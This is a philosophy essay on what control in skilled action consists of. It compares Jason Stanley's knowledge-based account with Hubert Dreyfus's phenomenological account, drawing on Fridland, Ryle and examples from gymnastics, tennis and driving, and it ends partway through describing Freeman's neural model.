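# Stanley, Dreyfus and the control exercised in skilled action

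## Control in skilled action and what an explanation of it must do

A skill is a capacity for goal-directed action that a person has improved by practice, such as playing tennis or the piano. Philosophers of skill ask what a practised performer has that a beginner lacks, and whether it is a kind of knowledge. Jason Stanley answers that skilled action depends on knowledge of facts. Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017), who drew on Maurice Merleau-Ponty's studies of bodily experience, answered that an expert responds directly to the situation, with no facts or rules in mind. Ellen Fridland (2014), in *They've lost control*, argued that both accounts overlook how a performer controls the details of a movement while making it, because both leave those details to automatic mechanisms.

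One of her examples is Gabby Douglas, a gymnast with three Olympic gold medals, on the balance beam. The beam is four inches wide, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Dominique Dawes' Guide to Watching Gymnastics*. Douglas has to take off with the right force and angle, arch her back the right amount, put her hands down in the right place, and recover if a foot slips. All this happens fast. For a back somersault on the beam, *Enhancing the learning of sports skills through verbal feedback* gives 0.08 seconds for the launching posture, with the hip almost straight at about 172 degrees. It gives 0.28 seconds for the main phase, with thighs and trunk at about 100 degrees, and 0.62 seconds for preparing to land.

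Fridland argues that even a gymnast, who has no opponent, must do more than repeat a fixed sequence, because the surface of the beam varies from one part to another and the gymnast has a slightly different wobble to overcome each time. These variations are small, but a gymnast who ignored them would fall off.

Control here is what accounts for exactly how a performer guides, adjusts and corrects an action as it unfolds. Fridland writes of "exact, nuanced, micromillimeter, microsecond adjustments". No muscle responds within a microsecond, so the units are rhetorical, but the corrections are certainly finer and quicker than anything a person could deliberate about one by one. Andrew Buskell (2015), in *How to be Skilful*, adds that control is the capacity behind the adjustments, not the adjustments themselves. A gymnast still has this capacity on a day when nothing goes wrong, and having it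 does not guarantee success. NBC DFW reports that Douglas fell on the first skill of her routine at the 2012 US championships.

The word "control" has other uses that are easily confused. One concerns whether to act at all, and philosophers have written about this control over decisions separately. Douglas can decide to attempt a difficult element or to leave it out, but that decision leaves most of the movement open. Randolph Clarke, whom *Deciding as Intentional Action* quotes, describes a woman named Sue who intends to dance to the Grateful Dead. While dancing, she swivels her hips intentionally, but in a way that she never planned and that her decision to dance did not settle.

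People also say that someone is in control of an action when they could stop it or step in. Harry Frankfurt's example is a driver coasting downhill, who may be in control of the car without constantly steering. Fridland accepts the point but adds that the driver surely does turn the wheel at many moments. Someone can be able to stop a movement without being able to shape it, or the reverse. A gymnast in mid-somersault can still affect how she lands although she can no longer call the somersault off, while a beginner standing on the beam can step down whenever she likes but has almost no control over the details of any movement she tries there. The dispute between Stanley, Dreyfus and Fridland is about the shaping of the movement.

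### Ryle on knowing how, the regress and habit

The terms of the dispute go back to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). Someone who knows that a bicycle has two wheels has knowledge-that, and someone who knows how to ride one has knowledge-how. Mylopoulos (2023), in *Skilled Action and Metacognitive Control*, gives two of Ryle's reasons for separating them. A person may perform well without being able to put what they know into words, and may know many truths about cycling without being able to cycle. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between declarative and procedural knowledge. In the tennis example of *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), a player uses declarative knowledge to learn the proper technique of a serve and procedural knowledge to carry it out with timing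 and precision.

Ryle opposed what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that an action is intelligent because the agent first considers a rule or a truth about how to do it and then applies it. His regress argument against this view runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the agent has first considered, intelligently, some proposition about how to perform it.
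2. Considering a proposition is itself something that people do, and they can do it well or stupidly, for example by picking a rule that has no bearing on the case.
3. So, by the supposition, intelligent considering requires the agent to have first considered a further proposition, about how to consider the first.
4. That further act requires another before it, and so on without end.
5. Nobody could then ever begin to act intelligently. People plainly do, so the supposition is false.

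Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, illustrates the argument with an everyday example. To follow instructions for putting something together, a person must know what a screw and a screwdriver are and how to use them. If every skilled performance needed instructions, applying those instructions would need further instructions, and so on. At least some skills must therefore work without instructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle himself put the point by saying that knowing-how is logically prior to knowing-that.

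How much the regress argument proves depends on its first step. If the intellectualist claims only that knowledge of facts guides an action, and not that the agent must first consider those facts in a separate act, the regress does not start. Stanley takes a similar position. Bäckström and Gustafsson object that he reads Ryle too narrowly and that the argument has a broader target than he recognises. Intellectualists today hold that knowledge-how is a kind of knowledge-that, or that knowledge-that guides skilled action, and neither view requires the agent to recite rules silently. Even on its most generous reading, the regress argument rules out only that Douglas consults a rule before each of her movements, and leaves open what does shape them.

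Ryle thought an action could be done without a prior thought and still not be mindless. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he contrasted skill with habit. Adults walk along a pavement without minding their steps. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark and in a high wind may not be reciting any rules, but he is on the watch, tests his footing and is ready for a slip. Each performance of a mere habit copies the ones before, whereas a skilled agent goes on learning, so that earlier performances change later ones. Bäckström and Gustafsson stress that Ryle meant this as a difference in kind, so a habit would not turn into a skill just by becoming more elaborate.

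An experiment on balancing bears on whether skill is a matter of routine. In *Skilled motor control of an inverted pendulum implies low entropy of states*, Catenacci Volpi, Greaves and colleagues (2023) had participants keep inverted pendulums of various lengths upright, which requires continual correction. If skill were routine, a good performer's actions should vary less. If skill lay in keeping the pendulum where one wants it, the pendulum's positions should vary less, but the actions need not. Skilled control went with low entropy (a measure of spread and unpredictability) in the pendulum's states and high entropy in the actions. So an expert's steadiness can come from varied movement, as it does for Ryle's mountaineer.

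Yet varied correction is not enough to show intelligence, since a thermostat also varies its output to keep a room at a steady temperature. The experiment counts against the view that skill is a fixed routine, but the corrections could still come from a flexible mechanism.

### Representation, automatic processes and levels

A representation is a state of mind or brain that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate, fulfilled or unfulfilled. *The Role of Information in Knowledge-How* analyzes catching a ball, which involves opening the hand at the right moment and adjusting it to the force of the ball. Suppose that some state in the catcher represents when the ball will arrive. If that state is wrong, the hand closes too early or too late. Many scientists who study movement posit states of this kind. Dreyfus thought that expert action could do without representations, so he would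 dispute the claim that Douglas represents her landing.

An automatic process runs without needing attention or a decision at the time, as when a practised driver changes gear while talking to a passenger. It was once common to treat automatic and non-automatic processes as mutually exclusive categories, each with a fixed set of features. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2021), in *Skilled Action Control*, report that many psychologists have abandoned this view because the supposed marks of automaticity do not reliably occur together and many of them come in degrees. A process might be too fast for conscious intervention, for instance, and still depend on what the person is trying to do. Calling a process automatic therefore leaves open whether it can be intelligent.

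Philosophers also distinguish the personal level from the subpersonal. Personal-level states, such as Douglas's intention to stay on the beam, belong to the whole agent. Subpersonal processes belong to parts of the agent, as when her motor system sets the tension in a calf muscle. This distinction does not match the previous one exactly, because the gear change is automatic but is still something the driver does. Much of the argument about skill concerns how the two levels interact, since the tension in the calf must somehow serve an intention that contains nothing about calves.

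### Four demands on an account of skill

The example of Douglas suggests that an account of skilled action should explain why the agent's adjustments are precise, why they fit the agent's goals, why they improve with deliberate practice, and how a skilled performer differs from an unskilled one with the same intention.

Precision here means fitting the correction to the disturbance, as well as keeping the margin of error small. The surface and the wobble differ each time, and a slightly different disturbance would call for a different correction. An account should therefore explain how the performer comes to make the correction that suits that particular disturbance.

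A response can be precise without serving any of the agent's aims. The pupil, for example, narrows in bright light whatever the person is trying to do. Douglas's corrections, however, depend on what she wants. A gymnast who means to hold a pose should deal with a wobble differently from one who means to go straight into the next element. An explanation of skilled control must account for this dependence. Mylopoulos and Pacherie describe a large consensus that skilled control is intelligent, flexible and acutely sensitive to the agent's goals, plans and strategies.

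Fridland holds that many abilities improve with experience, but that skills improve through effortful attention to the ability itself. She mentions a yoga student who knows that her knee should be at 90 degrees, can sometimes put it there, and practises to do so more exactly. Buskell reads this practice requirement mildly, so that performers must be deeply engaged and intend to improve but need not have that intention consciously in mind. He also challenges Dreyfus to explain what experts are still honing when they rehearse pieces they can already play, which any account of skilled action has to explain.

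The comparison between performers is perhaps the clearest of the four, because the performers intend the same thing. Buskell imagines himself and the concert pianist Angela Hewitt each playing Bach's *Goldberg Variations* with all the right notes at the right tempo, and Hewitt's performance still sounds better. But he grants that she also knows more musical history and theory, which may account for some of the difference. A cleaner case would compare Douglas with a newcomer to the beam who has studied the coaching manual and intends exactly the same move. The newcomer will not get the same result, and an account of skill should explain what she lacks.

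These demands come from Fridland's case and are weighted towards the features that interest her. Mylopoulos and Pacherie would add at least two more: how efficiently experts choose and act, and the distinctive experience of performing well. The demands also suit bodily skills best. Buskell complains that an account built on athletes leaves out people like the insult comic, whose quick replies hardly seem to need any sensitivity of movement.

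Stanley might deny that a theory of skill must explain precision. In a 2013 paper, he and the neuroscientist John Krakauer distinguish the smoothness and accuracy that movements gain through practice from skill proper. On that view, a theory of skill can leave them to motor science. He might also say that the newcomer and Douglas differ in what they know, even if their intentions match.

Dreyfus would object earlier, to the terms of the demands themselves. Fridland notes that he denies that skill is a kind of intentional action, so "the same intention" is a doubtful starting point for him. He would also deny that whatever involves no representation must be mere mechanism, since he thought a performer could be directed at the situation without representing it. Cappuccio (2023) still defends the anti-representationalist approach against intellectualists and those who mix the two kinds of guidance.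 On this view, the fit between an adjustment and a goal is real, but it is a mistake to look in the performer's head for a goal that the adjustment has to match.

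## Stanley's account of skill as guided by knowledge of facts

Stanley's account began as a claim about knowledge-how and later became a theory of skill. In *Knowing How* (2001), he and Timothy Williamson proposed that a person who knows how to do something knows, of some way of doing it, that it is a way for them to do it. A swimmer knows, of a certain way of moving through water, that she could swim by moving that way. Since this is a fact about her, knowing how to swim is a kind of knowledge-that.

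Stanley's argument in *Know How* (2011) starts from how people talk about knowledge. Someone who knows where to find an Italian newspaper in New York knows a true answer to a question, and knowing of one reasonably priced shop is enough. Stanley treats knowing when to swing a racket the same way, and he sees no reason why "how" should introduce a different kind of state. Some critics reply that other languages treat "how" differently. French speakers, for instance, put a bare infinitive after *savoir*.

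Stanley has a better reply than the grammatical one. He argues that the usual doubts about knowledge-how apply equally to knowing when and where. The philosopher Alva Noë observed that a dog called Pip clearly knows how to catch a Frisbee, whereas it is an open question whether dogs grasp propositions. Stanley answers that Pip just as clearly knows when to leap and where to find his bone. So either dogs know some facts, or knowing where a bone is does not count as knowing a fact, which is hard to believe.

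### Practical modes of presentation

Suppose Hannah has never ridden a bicycle. Her friend Susan points to John, who is riding past, and says, "That is a way for you to ride one." Susan is right and Hannah believes her, so Hannah now knows that John's way of riding a bicycle is a way for her to ride one, but she still does not know how to ride a bicycle.

Stanley and Williamson concluded that she must also grasp the way under a practical mode of presentation. The idea of a mode of presentation comes from the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that people can think of one thing in two ways without realising that it is the same thing. Christopher Peacocke, whom Stanley quotes, describes a pianist who can think of a chord as something to play without knowing which notes are in it. This way of thinking is practical because it is tied to action. When the pianist acts on an intention to play the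 chord, thought of in this way, he tries to make certain movements, and if conditions are good he makes them.

Critics have called practical modes of presentation mysterious or ad hoc. Stanley replies that anyone who accepts Frege's idea must accept practical ways of thinking as well as other ways, and Carlotta Pavese has since developed a theory of them. A harder worry is that perhaps only someone who can already ride a bicycle can think of riding in a practical way. In that case the ability would explain the knowledge, and Stanley's account requires the reverse.

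Katherine Hawley's example of a skateboarder gives Stanley's account a little support. The skateboarder has mastered a sequence of moves that will impress the kids at the park, but she does not yet know that it will. She has a practical grasp of the routine but does not know how to impress the kids, because she lacks knowledge of a fact. With riding or swimming, though, people usually gain the practical grasp and the knowledge that it works at the same time, so it is harder to tell which of them explains the skill.

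Stanley also separates knowledge-how from ability. He argues that a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play, because she knows a way to play that would work in normal circumstances. Noë objects that such cases show very little, since a swimmer with no water nearby can still swim in the sense that matters. Noë seems right about the swimmer, but the pianist has lost more than an opportunity, so her case favours Stanley.

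In the opposite case, a person has the ability without the knowledge. Irina is badly wrong about how to perform a Salchow, a jump in figure skating, but a neurological abnormality makes her do it correctly whenever she tries. In a survey that Stanley cites, 86 per cent of participants judged that she is able to do the jump but does not know how, and 12 per cent said that she knows how. Because Irina gets the takeoff and landing right in spite of what she is trying to do, it would be strange to credit her with controlling them.

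### The boxer who cannot describe what he knows

Many skilled people cannot state the facts that guide them, though one might expect them to if skill involves knowing facts. Stanley imagines a punch-drunk boxer who still fights well against a southpaw, a left-handed opponent, but is bad at describing how he does it. The boxer can, however, swing his fists and say "this is how you fight a southpaw".

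If the boxer is allowed to use the word "this", he has put his knowledge into words, and many of the skilled people whose knowledge is supposed to be beyond words could do the same. If "this" is not allowed, a lot of ordinary factual knowledge cannot be put into words either. Someone who sees the edge of a strange object can know that this object is partly hidden and have no other way to describe it. A person with total amnesia can know "I am confused" without being able to say who is confused. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, add Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of knowing how a clarinet sounds.

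A person also does not need to remember how they came to know a fact. People know that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 after forgetting where they read it, and a cyclist who has forgotten learning to ride can likewise still have factual knowledge of how to ride. These replies are convincing up to a point, since factual knowledge does not require a description. But the boxer's sentence gets its content from the swing that accompanies it. Someone who heard the sentence over the telephone would learn nothing about fighting southpaws, and whatever makes the swing good has to be in place before "this" can refer to the swing.

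### Acting on knowledge without consulting it

Stanley escapes Ryle's regress only if knowledge of facts can guide a movement directly, and he takes an example of this from Carl Ginet. A woman leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door without saying anything to herself, yet she acts on her knowledge that the door opens that way. If Ryle can allow that knowledge-how guides action directly, Stanley sees no reason to deny that knowledge-that can too.

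On this picture, novices and experts differ in how they apply what they know. A novice at basketball has to remind herself to bend her knees and follow through on a jump shot, and doing this in a game gets in her way. With practice, automatic mechanisms come to apply the knowledge directly. Stanley describes these mechanisms as "perfectly general". The same ones serve for catching a baseball and for throwing it, so an expert's knowledge of how to catch differs from her knowledge of how to throw only in the facts known.

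Handedness is hard to reconcile with this view. A right-handed pitcher can know everything a coach could tell her about throwing and still throw badly with her left hand. If the mechanisms are general, they should work for both arms. Stanley could say that she lacks a practical grasp of throwing left-handed, but then that grasp accounts for the entire difference and itself needs explaining. Two years later, when his account had a second component, he and Krakauer used the same contrast between throwing with the dominant and nondominant hand to introduce what a theory of skill should explain.

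### Stanley and Krakauer's argument

Stanley and Krakauer begin by claiming that people typically show skill in intentional actions. They use Elizabeth Anscombe's test, on which an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the agent why she did it and expect a reason. For example, we can ask an archer why she picked up her bow. It makes no sense to ask people for their reasons when their gut contracts or their hand jerks back involuntarily, and nobody calls these movements skilled.

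They find support in a remark of Aristotle's. In a craft, he held, someone who makes mistakes on purpose is better than someone who makes them by accident, whereas the reverse is true of virtue. Medical knowledge can produce disease as well as health, but heat can only heat. Ryle's clown also illustrates the idea that being able to choose to get things wrong is a mark of skill. He trips and tumbles as clumsy people do, but on purpose, after much rehearsal, where the children can see him and without getting hurt.

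Stanley and Krakauer deny that improved perception is a skill, because it is not under voluntary control. People get better with practice at judging the orientation of lines, but they cannot simply decide to see a line as tilted. Stanley and Krakauer respond to the apparent counterexample of wine tasting by arguing that a professional taster weighs several factors in reaching a verdict and could deliberately give a wrong one.

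They explain this choice by appeal to knowledge. To have a skill, they argue, a person must know what to do to initiate the action. An archer knows that she could start shooting by fitting an arrow to the bow. If she can do this and knows that she can, it is up to her whether she shoots. The knowledge need not be the same on every occasion. A sailor relies on different facts when setting out in a storm than in a calm, and knowledge of both sets of facts belongs to skill at sailing.

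This account could lead to a regress, though a different one from Ryle's. The archer can know that she could shoot by fitting the arrow only if she is able to fit it, and fitting it may also be a skill that requires its own initiating knowledge, and so on. Stanley and Krakauer answer that the regress stops at basic actions such as grasping an object or lifting an arm. These are under voluntary control, but adults do not acquire or improve them by training, so they are not skills and require no further knowledge.

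The reply works, but it defends only a modest claim. A newcomer to the balance beam also knows how to begin, by stepping up and raising her arms, so initiating knowledge cannot be what distinguishes Gabby Douglas from her. Stanley and Krakauer claim only that even minimal skill requires this knowledge, which is enough to challenge the view that skill is independent of factual knowledge. They attribute the expert's greater skill to motor acuity and to knowing more about which actions to choose and when.

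In 2012, Krakauer and two colleagues introduced the motor science term "motor acuity" to describe how practice makes movements smoother and less variable. Stanley and Krakauer compare it to perceptual acuity, such as a trained ability to detect the tilt of lines, and hold that it is not knowledge. They think neuroscientists have mistaken this one component of skill for the whole, partly because of the amnesic patient H.M., who improved at a drawing task he could not remember practising.

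The two components develop together. A learner selects an action, on a coach's instructions or her own, and practice then makes that action more precise. People continue to use knowledge after they have acquired the skill. A tennis player in mid-rally can switch from a groundstroke to a drop shot because of where the opponent is standing. To adopt the Fosbury flop, in which the athlete goes over the bar backwards, high jumpers first had to learn that it could be done and then develop acuity at the unfamiliar movement.

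### One drop shot

The tennis player's change of mind is a good test of this division. Suppose she is preparing to hit a groundstroke, a full shot played after the bounce, and sees that her opponent is far behind the baseline. She instead plays a drop shot, a soft shot meant to fall just over the net.

Her knowledge explains why she changes her shot, since she knows that he is too far back to reach a short ball easily and that she could play one now. Her knowledge also explains the general form of the stroke, because she has learned to open the racket face, slow the swing and cut under the ball. Stanley and Krakauer describe this as selecting the correct "average action". Acuity explains how close this stroke comes to that average. A weaker player with the same plan may hit one ball into the net and float the next up to the service line.

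Suppose the ball stays lower than she expected, and her wrist drops slightly to get under it. If she had noticed the low bounce and decided on another shot, knowledge would have guided the action again. But she makes no new choice, so on this account the adjustment must belong to acuity. The definition of acuity fits this badly, because less variable movement would be a disadvantage if every bounce needs a slightly different wrist position. The ball's landing point should vary less, much as the good performers in the pendulum experiment kept the pendulum steady with varied actions. Even if acuity covers the adjustment, the term describes what practice achieves without explaining why the wrist dropped by the right amount. Fridland's charge of mere mechanism is aimed at this gap.

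Krakauer later divided the same stroke more finely. He told Kim (2021), in an interview for *Planning, knowledge, and motor skill*, that a player has to select the drop shot, retrieve it quickly enough that the opponent has no time to run in, and then execute it accurately. He also argued that people plan the goal of a movement but not its velocity, acceleration or direction. If he is right, the player's plan does not specify the angle of the wrist.

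Krakauer was more willing than in 2013 to accept that a skilled person may no longer need explicit knowledge. He called such knowledge a scaffold that a person can remove once a performance is automatic. He also spoke of taking away the training wheels, an image Dreyfus had used against the idea that experts still follow rules. His example was his own six-digit cash-machine code, which his fingers can enter although he can no longer say what it is. Stanley could treat this case like that of the boxer and answer that Krakauer still knows that *this* is the code. Krakauer still thought that knowledge has a role in tennis, however. He doubted that Rafael Nadal or Roger Federer would necessarily play very well if they lost the kind of memory that H.M. lost, even if they had already learned the game.

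### Skill as a disposition to know

In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) recast the account, proposing that a skill is a disposition to form the knowledge suitable for guiding an action of the relevant kind. On their view, a skill manifests directly in states of knowledge and indirectly in the actions those states guide.

The account's main attraction is that the knowledge guiding an action can be new each time. There is no general rule for when a defender will fall for a feint, and even if there were, a basketball player would have to apply it in an instant. A skilled player comes to know that this defender is likely to fall for one now. The words "this" and "now" tie the knowledge to the moment of acting, so she need not have had it beforehand. Stanley and Williamson cite research on cricket, in which the ball may travel at 160 kilometres per hour. Advanced batsmen pick up information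 about its path from the motion of the bowler's arm and hand before the ball is released.

The proposal also answers Ryle's objection that people learn a fact at a particular moment but acquire a skill gradually. Dispositions come in degrees, and with practice a player may come to know the relevant facts sooner, know more of them, or get better information.

For control, the change matters most in explaining small adjustments during the action, where the earlier account was weakest. If knowledge can arise during the action, the player might come to know, as the ball bounces, that the racket has to go this low. The knowledge would then be as fine-grained as the adjustment. But the cricket research concerns what batsmen pick up before the bowler releases the ball, which helps them select a shot. It does not show that new knowledge guides each small correction after the swing has begun. Stanley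 and Williamson leave open what guidance is. They mention one possible account, by Peter Railton, on which an agent guided by a norm tends to notice departures from it and tries to correct them. This sounds like control, but it also sounds slow, and a player whose wrist adjusts to a low bounce may notice nothing.

Stanley and Williamson's treatment of strength raises a further difficulty. Two people lift weights with the same technique, but one manages 100 pounds and the other 150. Stanley and Williamson say that they are equally skilled, because they are disposed to know the same things and differ only in brute strength. By the same reasoning, two tennis players who know the same things but differ in precision should be equally skilled, but no one would say that they are. Stanley and Williamson avoid this result by suggesting that motor ability is plausibly also a disposition to know. They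 imagine a neuroscientist, paralysed from birth, who has learned everything books could teach about movement. After an operation, his motor acuity lets him grasp propositions he could not grasp before, and grasping them allows him to ride a bicycle.

The 2013 account treated acuity as separate from knowledge, whereas this one treats it as a source of knowledge. The two positions are compatible, since something can provide knowledge without being knowledge, as eyesight does. But the claim about motor ability takes up only a few lines, even though without it precision would fall outside skill, as strength does.

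Other objections concern the disposition to know. Pavese imagines someone who reliably comes to know the answers to mathematical problems by trusting a good phone app. He is not skilled at mathematics, so such a disposition is not enough for skill. Riley (2017), in *What skill is not*, argues that it is not necessary either. A person may be determined not to use her skill, or to form any of the knowledge that goes with it, and still be just as skilled.

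Stanley and Williamson could reply that reluctance might hide a disposition to know, much as hard packing stops a fragile glass from breaking when struck but leaves it fragile. The comparison is imperfect because the packing is outside the glass, while the reluctance is part of the person. Riley considers four replies on behalf of such theories and rejects them all.

### Noë on voluntary errors, and the priority of knowledge

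Noë doubts that deliberate error is a mark of skill. Reading and playing the guitar are as skilled as anything people do, but a fluent reader cannot choose to see writing as mere squiggles, and a guitarist cannot choose to find the instrument strange in his hands, though both can pretend to.

Stanley and Krakauer can reply that Noë has changed the example. The guitarist cannot alter at will how the instrument feels to him, but he can play a wrong note on purpose, and playing is the exercise of the skill. They remark that it is more natural to call someone skilled at speaking French than at understanding it. They also apply the requirement of initiating knowledge to a large class of skills, not to all skills. Deliberate error is even evidence of fine control, since, as Stanley and Williamson note, only a very skilled player can lose on purpose without appearing to. Such a player has to miss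 by a believable margin, so the details of her stroke must depend on what she intends.

Noë has a stronger point about where skill begins. Children take a long time to learn to recognise colours and tell them apart, even though seeing colours looks like a basic capacity, and what people perceive depends on what they know and are trying to do. If knowledge affects perceptual acuity, it may affect motor acuity too, and the line between knowledge and motor acuity, the two components of skill, becomes hard to draw. Stanley could accept a blurred line, but he would then have to explain how knowledge affects the movement itself, a question he could leave to others while he kept the two components separate.

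In *Knowledge and skill*, a commentary on Stanley and Krakauer's paper, van Dijk and Bongers (2013) agree that skill and knowledge depend on each other but object to the order of explanation. Stanley and Krakauer treat knowledge as a separate state that lies beneath the performance, starts it and then guides it, which van Dijk and Bongers call a "vertical" way of explaining behaviour. They prefer the "horizontal" explanation they find in Dreyfus and Merleau-Ponty, which locates an expert's knowledge in what she does in particular situations rather than in a hidden state that causes her actions. On their reading, Dreyfus never denied that experts have knowledge.

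Stanley had a fair answer to this in 2013, when he and Krakauer described a "continuing symbiosis" between knowledge and the components of skill that are not knowledge. Each makes more of the other possible, and they declined to say what skill ultimately is. A player learns that she could try a drop shot, practises it, and discovers by practising when it works, so neither component has to come first. Stanley and Williamson's 2017 theory is no longer neutral, because it defines skill by the knowledge that skill produces. They would have to defend the priority of knowledge, and their best argument for it is a comparison with strength, in which they say that without knowledge nothing would distinguish a skill from a mere ability.

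## Dreyfus's account of skill as response to the situation without representation

Dreyfus and Stanley agree that beginners follow rules that they keep in mind. Stanley holds that the expert still applies what she knows, but automatically. But Dreyfus (2002) argues in *Intelligence without representation* that experts normally no longer follow the rules, and that neither learning nor skilled action requires representations in the mind or the brain.

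Dreyfus's method is phenomenological, meaning that he starts from what acting is like for the person who acts. He took two of his main ideas from Merleau-Ponty and added a five-stage description of adult learning, which he had developed with his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research.

### Five stages of learning to drive

A driving instructor starts the novice with features that anyone can recognise without experience, such as the speedometer reading, and with rules that mention only those features, such as shifting into second gear at ten miles an hour. At this stage the learner follows rules like a computer running a program. She will not drive well, because the gear rule makes no allowance for hills or heavy loads, and Dreyfus points out in *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition* that a car stalls in either case if the driver shifts too soon.

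The advanced beginner has heard enough engines to tell when one is racing and when it is straining. She can now follow the maxim to shift up when the engine races and down when it strains. Unlike the novice's rule, a maxim helps only someone who already has some experience. She had to learn the sounds from examples, because no list of features would have taught her to recognize them. She still follows an instruction, but applying it now depends on her ability to recognize those sounds.

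With more experience the learner recognises far more than she can take into account, and she has no sense yet of what matters. The competent driver deals with this by choosing a plan, which settles what to look at and what to ignore. On a curved freeway off-ramp, she considers her speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry she is in, and decides that she is going too fast. Then she decides whether to ease off the accelerator, lift her foot altogether or brake. Because the choice is hers, she feels responsible for the result, and is relieved if she gets round the curve and shaken if she starts to skid. Dreyfus thinks a learner who stays detached will stagnate, because these feelings strengthen the responses that work and inhibit the others.

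A proficient driver approaching a curve in the rain immediately feels that she is going too fast and needs to slow down, but she still has to use rules to decide how. Dreyfus says that people take longer to learn how to respond to a situation than how to see what is going on, because there are far more ways of responding than of seeing.

The expert does not make this decision either. Her foot comes off the accelerator and presses the brake as hard as it should. According to Dreyfus, long experience has led her brain to divide situations that once seemed alike into smaller classes, each with its own response. On his account, seeing the situation is enough to trigger the response. He cites an estimate that a chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position, and thinks driving probably involves a similar number of typical situations.

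Dreyfus argues in *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* that someone who only responds to one situation after another can still pursue a long-range strategy, without having the objective in mind. He reasons that if she does in each situation what has worked before, she will achieve what she achieved before. When something happens that is new to her, she is startled and at best falls back to competence.

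Dreyfus supports the stages with examples like these rather than measurements of learners. The stages plausibly describe how a driver comes to choose the right response, but they explain less well how she adjusts it. Two curves in the same class can differ a little in slope or wetness and need slightly different pressure on the brake. Smaller classes would reduce the mismatch, but the driver would then meet each class too seldom to learn a response to it. The difficulty doesn't show up in chess, because a move is equally good however the hand carries the piece. Dreyfus grants that a being with no body could master chess on an imagined board. He relies on a different idea, maximal grip, to explain adjustments made during a movement.

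### Solicitations and the intentional arc

Dreyfus holds that what a person has learned shows in how the world looks to her. When an expert driver approaches a wet curve too fast, her speed looks too high to her, and the curve draws her foot towards the brake. Dreyfus calls this kind of pull a solicitation and distinguishes it from an affordance, the psychologist J. J. Gibson's term for what surroundings allow a creature to do. In *Response to McDowell* (2007), he gives the example of a door, which affords going out whether or not anyone wants to leave. The doorknob solicits only someone on her way out, whose hand is already shaping to grip it.

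According to Dreyfus, a chair can solicit sitting only because human legs bend backwards at the knee, people have learned to sit, and they grew up where people sit on chairs. He remarks that a chair would not solicit sitting in traditional Japan. What a person feels drawn to do therefore depends on the body's structure, its general skills and the skills it has acquired from a culture.

Merleau-Ponty's term "intentional arc" refers to the loop in which skill develops. A driver responds to a curve, the response goes well or badly, and she comes to see later curves in finer detail, which draw more exact responses from her. Dreyfus contrasts this with the theory of Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology. Husserl held that a person who sees the front of an object expects it to have a back because it reminds her of similar objects. Merleau-Ponty objected that any two experiences are similar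 in many respects, so the present one can call up the right memory only if the perceiver already understands what she is looking at. The memory therefore cannot explain that understanding.

The objection counts against a theory on which experts consult stored cases. It has little force against Stanley's view, since his expert need not remember anything in particular. Where Stanley and Williamson say that a basketball player comes to know that this defender will fall for a feint now, Dreyfus would say that the defender's stance solicits a feint. Both descriptions fit the same moment, but they differ over whether the player is in a state that could be true or false, and the experience of playing does not obviously settle that.

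In 2002 Dreyfus illustrated the arc with simulated neural networks. A trainer gives such a network an input and changes the strengths of its connections until it produces the output the trainer considers right. Similar inputs then produce similar outputs, although the network has kept no record of the training examples. Dreyfus added that a network without a human body, or any emotional response to success and failure, would be very unlikely to respond alike to the things people treat as similar. The illustration shows that past experience can shape a response without stored memories of particular occasions, but it leaves open whether the changed connections represent anything.

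### The tennis swing

A visitor to a gallery moves towards or away from a picture until she can see both the whole and the details, usually without thinking about the distance. Merleau-Ponty took this as an example of the body's general tendency to seek the best hold on its surroundings, which Dreyfus calls maximal grip. When a person's relation to her situation could be better, she feels a tension and moves in a way that relieves it, without needing to know what the best relation would be.

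Dreyfus applies this to a tennis swing. A beginner tries to watch the ball, keep the racket perpendicular to the court and hit the ball squarely. An expert absorbed in the game feels more as if her arm goes up and finds the right position by itself. The movement completes what Dreyfus calls a gestalt, a pattern of court, running opponent and approaching ball that she experiences as a whole. She cannot picture the completed pattern in advance, but she can sense whether she is getting closer to it.

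This account explains the low bounce better than motor acuity does. If the ball bounces lower than the player expected, her racket is too high for it, and the tension lasts until her wrist has dropped far enough. The size of the error determines the size of the correction, so she does not need a ready-made response for every height of bounce.

But the ball, the court and the opponent do not alone determine where the racket should go. The same ball could suit a drop shot or a lob, and the best racket position differs for each. The optimum must therefore depend partly on what the player is trying to do. Dreyfus can accept this, since he holds that solicitations depend on what a person is engaged in. Her aim would then affect the swing by changing what she feels drawn to do. This idea is promising, but he does not explain how changing her mind during the swing could change this pull.

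Dreyfus was arguing against John Searle, a colleague at Berkeley, who held that in an intentional action a mental state represents the goal and causes the movement. Dreyfus accepts that an action has conditions of success. A tennis shot that lands out, for example, has failed. But he denies that the player must have those conditions in mind, even unconsciously.

### How a movement could reach a goal that nobody represents

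Merleau-Ponty compared skilled movement to a soap bubble. A bubble starts as a misshapen film and becomes a sphere because each bit of soap responds to the forces acting on it. The spherical shape plays no part in causing this. Dreyfus uses the comparison to show that a system can reach a definite end state without representing it. The comparison does show this, but a tennis player, unlike a bubble, learns to swing better and can still miss.

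Dreyfus raises a difficulty for his own account with the children's game of "hot" and "cold". The searcher follows the hints without knowing where they lead, much as the player follows the tension in her swing. But the person giving the hints has to know where the object is. If the player's brain supplies the hints, it seems that something in her brain must represent the goal after all.

Dreyfus finds an answer in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, whose example is a rabbit. He describes Freeman's model as follows.

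1. Success and failure in a type of situation change the strengths of the connections between the rabbit's neurons.
2. When the rabbit meets a similar situation, what it perceives sets off a burst of activity across many neurons. Some patterns of activity take more energy to maintain than others, so one can picture the possible patterns as a landscape of hills and valleys.
3. The activity tends towards patterns that take less energy, as a ball rolls downhill. The low point is an attractor, and the region around it from which activity runs down to it is a basin of attraction.
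4. In the part of the brain that controls movement, this process causes movements that tend to bring the activity closer to the bottom of the nearest basin.

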